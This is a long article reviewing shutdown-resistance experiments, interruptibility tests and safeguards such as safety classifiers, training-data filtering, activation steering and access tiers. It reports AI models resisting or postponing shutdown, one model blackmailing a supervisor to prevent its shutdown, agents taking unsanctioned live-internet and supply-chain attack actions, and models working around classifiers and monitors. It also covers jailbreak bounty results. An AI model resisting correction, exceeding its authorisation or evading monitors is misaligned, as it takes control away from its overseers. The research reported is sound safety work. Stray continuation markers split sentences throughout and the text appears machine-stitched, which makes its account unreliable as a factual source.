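The version that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade published in 2026 covers thirteen models and counts a model as resisting if it answers further problems after the warning. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A user instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when the user also told it that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the user told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

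Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4 resisted shutdown more often under stricter wording, rising from 93% to 97%, whereas Thorstad reports a drop. The two accounts probably differ in where the instruction was placed. Thorstad's figures are for the user's message, and Palisade also tried the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model. If so, an instruction that nearly eliminates resistance when placed in the user's message may do nothing in the system prompt.

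*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reply from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team scored more strictly than Palisade by counting anything except an immediate shutdown as a failure, even a pause to look around. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when told in advance that it must comply. When the instructions said that shutdown came before everything else and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when the team added that the operator would wipe it and install a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the same instructions.

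Gemini needed an explanation of how to comply because it sometimes ended its turn without doing anything, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Its written reasoning shows that it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the failures without an advance warning and 89% of those with one. Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, and classed the danger as one of accidents.

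A commenter on the post objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is the reasoning Omohundro predicted. An explicit instruction can override it in one case, but developers cannot write one for every harmful shortcut. A team member replied that the test shows only an agent protecting its assigned task, and is not evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. The agent keeps running under either interpretation, so the disagreement is about the remedy. Clearer instructions would solve a problem of ambiguity, but the commenter expects this reasoning to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

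Thorstad adds that Palisade used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance after clear instructions. But a developer's customers write their own instructions, which are often less clear than Google DeepMind's. In a small replication on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs even though its instructions asked it to allow shutdown. The same model had always complied when given Google DeepMind's wording.

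### Interrupting an agent in the middle of a task

The models Palisade tested learned about the shutdown one step before it happened, but an operator who sees something going wrong will usually have to interrupt without warning. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested such interruptions by giving agents a routine health check to run on a server and sending a halt notice after their first or second command. An agent passed only if it issued no further commands.

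OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini failed to stop in all 40 trials, running about 2.5 more commands on average. In half of the trials, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it all 20 times but still finished the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the same set-up.

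When the notice appeared at login and told automated visitors to leave, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials, although it never stopped once it had begun work. This fits the idea that an unfinished task makes an agent less likely to obey an order to stop. But Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew less often at login (11 of 20 trials) than in the middle of a task.

In a further test of six models, Munirathinam found that agents stopped when asked in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28. When software around the agent ended its activity as soon as the notice appeared, the agent stopped in 120 of 120 trials, as the software's design guaranteed. Several of these models are old and the samples are small, so the individual rates are weak evidence about current products.

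Operators may also want to redirect an agent without stopping it, and the Singapore Consensus counts this as part of interruptibility. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted agents during long web tasks by changing what the user wanted, and found that even powerful models had difficulty adapting.

### ShutdownMod

Researchers usually write scenarios specifically to test shutdown, which limits their variety and can make them easy to recognise. Biyani and colleagues instead took records of agents at work, cut each one short, inserted a request to stop and observed what a model did next. Their method, ShutdownMod, works with any such record, including one from a different model.

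The experiment used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks to carry out by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between developers and a coding agent. The six requests were a direct instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident that needed the agent's computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, cancellation of the task, and a notice that the agent had used 95% of its token budget. Testing each request at ten positions in each record, with seven models, required 63,000 planned evaluations.

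A model told to stop could do so, postpone or refuse. It could also ask the surrounding software to check the request's digital signature, which shows who sent it, but it didn't have to. Its instructions identified the trusted operator in advance, and every request in the main trials was genuine. Postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task counted as non-compliance.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
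|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These non-compliance rates are far below Palisade's, and Grok 4.6 complied much more often than Grok 4 did. But the tests differ too much to establish a trend, since the models in ShutdownMod were told explicitly how to respond to a shutdown request.

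The non-compliance rates also leave out some failed stops. On Terminal-Bench, 90.3% of replies registered a stop and 3.6% were non-compliant. The remaining 6.0% did neither, for instance because the reply was empty or malformed. Such replies are not resistance, but they leave the operator without a confirmed stop. They made up 20.0% of DeepSeek's replies and 6.1% of Fable 5's, although Fable 5 had no non-compliance on that benchmark.

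Compliance depended heavily on how the request was worded, but no single wording had the lowest compliance for every model. Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of production-incident requests on Terminal-Bench and 18.2% of direct instructions on SWE-chat. Non-compliance was lowest for task cancellations in all three sources, perhaps because cancellation leaves the agent nothing to finish.

The effect of timing was less consistent. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last. Claims that the work was nearly done also became more common. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end. On SWE-chat, it stayed roughly level.

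Biyani and colleagues also gave 19 models a single direct instruction to stop while working on SWE-bench tasks. The models had no way to check the instruction's signature. Fifteen failed to stop in 10% of trials or fewer, but Qwen 3.5 9B failed in 78%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed in 44%, while its Opus 5 and Fable 5 never did, so a good result for one model does not carry over to others from the same developer. The figures are noisy because each model had only 50 trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in 8% of these trials and in 18% of another set of 50 with the same wording.

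### Why agents carried on

A separate model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason they gave. On SWE-bench, 52.1% gave no reason. The most common reason on Terminal-Bench was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%), and on SWE-chat it was that the task took priority (25.8%). Suspicion is reasonable in an agent that routinely reads untrusted text. However, most of the suspicious replies came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check that could have shown whether the request was genuine.

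Some agents treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry. After the token-budget notice, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An operator who wants an agent to stop should therefore probably avoid giving a reason that resembles a deadline.

Other failures look like mistakes in using the controls. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies, the model accepted the order and asked for no extra time, but chose the command for postponing. Among SWE-chat failures to follow a direct instruction, the share was 46.2%. Google DeepMind's team had seen similar confusion in Gemini. A developer can reduce it by simplifying the stop command, without changing the model's inclinations.

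Models sometimes kept working after verifying that an instruction to stop was genuine. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its completed fix. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after a successful check, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench.

The SWE-chat share looks worse than it is because models checked most requests there. The published percentages imply that models failed to comply after about 1.1% of successful checks on SWE-chat and in about 2.0% of the remaining cases. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were 0.9% and 6%. Models chose when to check, so the checks may not have caused the lower failure rates after them.

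Agents often continued without saying so. Explicit postponements and refusals made up 70.5% of non-compliance on SWE-chat but only 17% on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench, where most of the other non-compliant agents just issued their next command. A monitor that detects only refusals would miss these agents, so it needs to check whether the activity has ended.

### Genuine and false stop requests

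Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues sent the same six requests as plain text, with nothing to show who had written them. Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Fable 5 without signatures, compared with 11.7% and 0.0% with them. These figures exaggerate the difference because unresolved replies count as non-compliance only in the trials without signatures. Rates of registered stops can be compared directly, and Fable 5's was 77.0% without signatures and 93.9% with them. About half of Fable 5's failures without signatures came from the token-budget notice alone.

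They also placed the overseer's emergency halt inside files and query results that the agent read. This time the agent was supposed to ignore the order. The table gives the share of requests on which each model stopped in the Terminal-Bench trials.

| Model | Genuine, all six wordings, with signature check | Genuine, all six wordings, no check | Genuine overseer's halt, no check | False overseer's halt, no check |
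|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 100% | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 100% | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 100% | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 100% | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 100% | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 96% | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 82% | 0 of 32 (0%) |

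The models that obeyed genuine requests most readily also tended to obey false ones most often. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that cannot check a request trade one failure for the other. Either failure can harm a developer, because an agent that ignores a genuine order may continue doing damage, and one that obeys a false order lets outsiders interrupt a customer's work.

The trade-off looks weaker when genuine and false requests have the same wording. Fable 5 obeyed 96% of the overseer's genuine halt requests and 3% of the false ones, so it could usually distinguish them by position alone. Kimi and DeepSeek also distinguished them fairly well. These figures come from only 50 genuine and 32 false requests per model, but they suggest that a model can learn some of this distinction without signatures.

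DeepSeek is also an exception because it registered far more stops without the signature check than with it. The check came with a stricter reply format, which may explain many of DeepSeek's unresolved replies. A safeguard against forged orders can therefore make genuine orders less reliable if the model has trouble using it.

These results also make Munirathinam's harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed his test by obeying a halt notice in a command's output, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed this one by obeying an order in a file. Both models acted on unauthenticated text they came across while working. A high compliance rate in such a test may therefore mean that the operator can easily stop the model, or that anyone can.

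In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar trade-off in a toy game about marshmallows. In one version, a user orders the model to take one marshmallow immediately, although waiting would earn two, so a model that obeys is exploitable. In the other, the user orders it to wait for three marshmallows, although it could start collecting at once and end up with fifteen. Obeying that order makes the model stoppable. Seven of the twelve models mostly obeyed both orders, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both. Another model waited as told but misunderstood when the game ended, which lowered its score.

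Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were stoppable without being exploitable. Opus 4.6 waited when told to in 5% of trials, and Opus 4.7 did so in all of them. Bühler and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can design models to be stoppable without being exploitable. But Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 waited in every trial of both versions of the experiment, and a model that simply preferred waiting would get the same score. The models also had no tools, so their choices had no effect outside the conversation.

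The main lesson for developers is to give stop orders an authenticated channel that files, web pages and other agents cannot write to. The surrounding software should verify each order before the model sees it. ShutdownMod let the model decide whether to verify, and GPT-5.6-Sol checked only 6.9% of requests on Terminal-Bench but stopped almost every time. It might well have stopped for a forged request too, but Biyani and colleagues did not test false requests with the signature check available. Developers should measure missed stops and false stops together, because a model can improve on one by getting worse on the other.

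### Stopping 30,000 agents at once

GPT-5.6-Sol's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench was 0.3%. At that rate, if a developer told 30,000 agents to stop, about 90 would keep running. Biyani and colleagues give a 95% range of 0.03% to 0.83% for this model, or 9 to 249 agents.

Fable 5 gave no non-compliant replies out of 3,000 on the same benchmark. Because the replies come from only 50 tasks, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its non-compliance rate between 0.1% and 6%, or 30 to 1,800 agents, depending on how similar the replies within each task are.

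The truth is probably between these extremes. The published margins of error for Qwen and DeepSeek on the same benchmark are about twice as wide as 3,000 independent replies would give, and roughly as wide as 600 to 800 would give. If Fable 5's replies were related to a similar degree, its bound would be about 0.4% to 0.5%, or between 110 and 150 agents.

All these figures average over six wordings, but in an emergency a developer would probably send every agent the same one. Without signatures, Fable 5 failed to stop on 4% of the overseer's halts and 70% of the token-budget notices. At those rates, out of 30,000 agents, 1,200 would keep running after the overseer's halt and 21,000 after the token-budget notice. These numbers are rough because each wording had only 50 trials, but they show why developers should choose and test the wording of an emergency order beforehand.

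Repeating the order might stop more agents, but ShutdownMod recorded the response to only one request. If the 90 remaining agents responded to a second order independently of the first, the expected number still running would fall to 0.27. But an agent that put its task ahead of the first order may well do the same with the second. Until someone measures the effect of repeated orders, a developer needs an external stop for any agents still running.

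### How far the results carry over

ShutdownMod used replayed sessions in which the surrounding software blocked the models' commands, and a registered stop did not show that a running process had permanently ended. All three sources involve software work, so the rates may not hold for agents that handle payments or negotiate with people. The agents' goals also came from the tasks they were working on, and Biyani and colleagues note that a model pursuing a harmful goal acquired in training might resist more.

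The method also does not detect agents that prevent a stop request from being sent. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails, inferred that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. If the threat worked, the agent would never receive a stop request, so ShutdownMod could not record a failure. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions related research on models that act to preserve another model. This behavior could weaken any arrangement where agents supervise each other.

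Evaluation awareness remains a problem even with real conversations. Before the stop request, outside judges gave an average probability of 0.43 that the SWE-chat sessions were tests. This rose to 0.79 once they had seen the request and the reply. The same judges gave genuine deployment transcripts 0.81, so the finished SWE-chat tests look about as realistic as actual use. They gave both benchmarks above 0.9 throughout.

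Models that suspect a test do not always behave better. Gemini 2.5 Pro often suspected a puzzle when it failed to comply. In 11 of the 19 trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 disobeyed the order to wait, it called the order a test or a manipulation. A model that suspects a trick may therefore look less obedient than it would be with a real operator.

The reasons models state may not be what causes their behaviour, so a developer who removes a stated reason may find that the behaviour continues. ShutdownMod's labels describe only the text of each reply. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* similarly notes that a preference for continuing over stopping in its forced-choice test does not demonstrate a motive of self-preservation.

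*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would hold in real deployment. The paper warns that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours realistically enough to score highly. Ordinary stops are much easier to test under real conditions, since a developer can interrupt its own agents during routine work and count how many stop.

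## Experiments on limiting what a model can do

An agent that ignores a stop request does less damage if its developer has limited what it can do. Developers can block dangerous requests, leave dangerous material out of the training data, adjust the model's internal activity as it runs, or reserve its full abilities for vetted customers. Blocking is the usual choice for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that 95% of the frontier language models it counted have safeguards, which rely heavily on filters that act while the model is in use. Only 1.4% of other biological AI models, such as those that design proteins, have any safeguards.

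### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

A safety classifier has to catch nearly every dangerous request, let almost all ordinary ones through, and use little enough compute to run on every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to build such classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow (explaining high-school chemistry, for example) and what it should block (acquiring restricted chemicals). A language model generated example conversations from the list, and Anthropic trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's request. The other checked the answer as the model produced it, estimating at every token whether the full answer would be harmful, so that it could cut the answer off partway.

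Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software that testing the classifier alone would not have revealed. The software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it.

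The early version refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. An improved version, trained to block chemical-weapons information, refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on Anthropic's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The 3,000-hour result comes from a different system than these figures for added refusals and compute, so quoting them together would be misleading.

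In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system after further tests exposed weaknesses. Their new classifier judges each answer together with the request that produced it, because an answer can look harmless out of context. This took 50% more computation, so they added a lighter check that runs first and sends only the exchanges it flags as suspicious to the full classifier. The lighter check never refuses anything by itself, so its false alarms use some computing time but don't block harmless requests.

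In the final version, the first-stage check is a linear probe. It takes numbers the model has already computed while producing each token, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results to give a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. During training they average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged. On live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with its own.

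The table compares four versions. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious failures found | Failures per million test queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
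| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| With a cheaper classifier in front | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| With a probe in front | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure is relative to the cost of the earlier classifiers, not the cost of running the model. If the earlier classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as they did in 2025, the new ones would add roughly 0.8%. This estimate is approximate because the earlier systems in the two papers were not identical.

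The saving is much better established than the gain in robustness. At the earlier design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The counts are therefore no real reason to think the probe version is more robust than the version with two classifiers.

The rates also don't show what a more determined attacker could achieve. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts outside the programme found some for the version with two classifiers after substantial effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that relies on classifiers should expect to keep testing and retraining them after release.

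At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists and chemists would probably get more than their share of these refusals.

The probe also has an advantage related to common-cause failure. On jailbreak attempts, its verdicts correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' verdicts did with each other. Pairing the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks in a fixed set of past attempts than pairing two separate classifiers did. A developer choosing a second layer may therefore gain more from a different kind of detector than from a larger one of the same kind.

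### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Classifiers of this kind protect only a model that the developer hosts, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. A limit that still applies after download must be built into the model itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data keeps models from learning it. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.

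The filter works in two steps. A list of keywords clears more than 90% of documents, and a small classifier reads the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keywords caught, about 8.4% of the main training set. Much of that material was harmless.

To measure what the models had lost, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. The benchmark is easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their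 general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension showed no apparent loss. In its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, says it expects better filters to do as well while discarding far less data.

The filtered models were also slow to learn the missing knowledge, even when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, have consistently failed within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It stopped working even after harmless further training of the sort that customers do routinely, whereas the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training.

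Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models answered well when a test supplied a passage containing the answer, so filtering offers much less protection when a model is an agent with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped in this case, and combining the two methods gave the best results overall, though no combination worked in every test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage themselves, so the model may add little danger in such cases.

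They also see a use for this weakness. A developer that hosts its model could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. The filter would stay fixed, but the developer could use access to the database as a lever.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the removed subjects. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

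It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier models. The test models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the public WMDP-Bio questions right. A much more capable model might work out some missing facts from related ones. Filtering is also slow to update for developers that release new models every few months, because they must choose the filter before training starts. If they discover a new danger later, they must retrain the model, whereas Sharma and colleagues could adapt their classifiers by rewriting the constitution and generating new examples.

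Results for models trained on DNA and protein sequences are less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined genome models, whose developers often leave dangerous pathogens out of the training data. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, harmful knowledge may persist in these models, and common techniques can recover it. In October 2026 AISI described filtering in protein models as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". One possible reason is that harmless organisms share much of their biology with dangerous ones, so a model can learn a good deal about dangerous organisms from harmless ones. If so, the durability that O'Brien and colleagues found in language models may not extend to biological models.

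### Steering a model through its internal activity

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. At some point in its processing, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, *h*. The developer replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a direction associated with some behaviour, such as refusing, and *α* sets the strength. Developers often find *v* by averaging *h* over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that don't.

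The method takes little compute, and an operator could turn *α* up or down at any moment, so it works as a lever. Researchers have tried it on the shutdown responses of a very small Qwen model. However, *v* rarely affects only one behaviour.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models, which gives 4,422 possible side effects per model. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric: steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, even when steering towards the second weakened the first. The paper's method could predict these effects before any steering, by ranking the likely ones and forecasting whether each behaviour would grow stronger or weaker. If the forecasts are also accurate on larger models, they could help developers who don't have time to test thousands of pairs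 for every release.

Some side effects weaken other safeguards. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. In its leading example, steering a model towards "self-awareness" alone let 42% of harmful requests succeed, and adding simple attacks raised the figure to 80%. A developer could easily steer a model this way for reasons unrelated to safety.

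*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that steering a model towards a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly. The steered model's harmful answers could be more practical than those from a model trained to behave the same way. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which the effects were mostly limited to the original subject, so the outcome may depend on how the developer constructs the steering vector.

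An easier alternative to steering is prompting, which means writing the desired behaviour into the model's instructions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared the two on two models, counting side effects on language quality, ability at tasks, safety and reliability. On neither model did any steering method offer a better trade-off between the intended effect and side effects than prompting. Some steering methods had beaten prompting on older benchmarks, which measure fewer side effects. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. The comparison depends partly on how one weighs the different side effects, but researchers had already questioned in 2025 whether steering had any practical advantage over prompting.

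Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, indicates that prompting can reduce a model's assistance with harmful requests. Without a system prompt or classifiers, the model avoided assisting with 94.67% of harmful requests. On Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. Failures therefore fell from about one in 19 to one in 210, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. Steering has not yet produced better results. The tests used single requests rather than sustained attacks, so they don't contradict the NCSC's advice against relying on prompting alone.

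### One model under different safeguards

With access tiers, a developer sells one model under different restrictions. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and again with their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026. In the 5.1 models, vetted customers get looser safeguards than the public. At launch, the looser biology safeguards were available through a verification programme, and the looser cybersecurity safeguards were due to follow.

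The cybersecurity safeguards also use a probe followed by a classifier. On most interfaces, the system still passes flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reported for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently across its tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on such work.

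The public tier withholds a lot of the model's capability. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known flaws in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed and all of the model's safeguards off. The model produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials.

Outside testers had little success getting comparable help from Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though four sessions produced one with its help. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 questions. Anthropic still describes breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The testers worked under contract for limited periods, so their results are better evidence that the safeguards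 prevent casual misuse than that they would stop a well-funded attacker.

These safeguards catch more ordinary work than the weapons classifiers do. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that the fallback in the June version triggered in under 5% of sessions. That isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests, but cybersecurity also overlaps with everyday programming far more than nerve agents overlap with school chemistry. Customers also had to accept 30-day retention of their data.

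Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. Anthropic now lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to work.

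The fallback makes a wide margin easier to tolerate. A programmer whose harmless request sets off the classifier still gets an answer, but from an older, weaker model. This works as long as that model is useful but not dangerous. Developers will have to recheck both conditions as they replace their models.

The tiers also depend on a reliable way to tell customers apart. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Access to the relaxed safeguards therefore has to depend on the customer's account rather than on what the customer tells the model.

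OpenAI has adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability under its safety framework. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and the company plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI has tightened the model's isolation, encrypted its saved copies and begun monitoring sessions in which the model uses tools.

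OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the safeguards must cover both malicious use of the model and unauthorised action by the model itself. Access tiers mainly address malicious use, because vetting customers establishes that they are trustworthy but doesn't make the model less likely to exceed its instructions.

### Two UK tests with classifiers off

AISI has twice tested how these models behave without their cyber classifiers. On July 28, 2026, in the evaluation that led to its incident report, it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had to attack a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Their instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI also gave them live internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use that access, which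 is a possible cause of what followed.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and that the maintainer of a software project rejected code an agent had submitted. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It began investigating within an hour of the discovery, according to Cyber Daily.

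About 8% of the runs went out of bounds, but this average is a poor guide to any one model's behavior, since five of the seven models never went out of bounds. All the runs also used the same challenge, and a different task or clearer instructions might have produced a very different percentage.

AISI published its second test, run entirely in simulation, on September 28. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, so one successful attack could affect many organisations that have no connection with the developer.

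OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be right if a model's restraint depends heavily on the situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now clarifies that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

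With the classifiers off, an agent is kept within its task mainly by the behaviour it learned in training. The AISI results indicate that this isn't enough for the most capable models. Suppose a classifier would stop 95% of such attacks by either model. Out of 10,000 runs under the simulated conditions, about 146 attacks by Astra would still succeed, compared with about 32 by Sol. A developer that relies on its classifier to make up for a new model's worse behaviour therefore has to improve the classifier to keep successful attacks from increasing.

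In practice, the classifier may not work equally well against both, because a more capable model can be better at getting around its safeguards. Anthropic caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. In the July incident, AISI benefited from also having network monitoring, which did not depend on the classifiers.

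None of these rates was measured on the models as the public gets them, with their classifiers on. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available in the configuration AISI used. The tests are more relevant to vetted customers and developers' own staff, who work with fewer restrictions, though the models they use may also have protections that AISI removed.

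The tests also don't show how many of the attacks the classifiers would have stopped. Developers built these classifiers largely to recognise people asking for harmful help, but in both tests the agent took illegitimate actions while carrying out a legitimate request. AISI could measure the classifiers' effect by repeating its simulation with them turned on, at no risk to real organisations.

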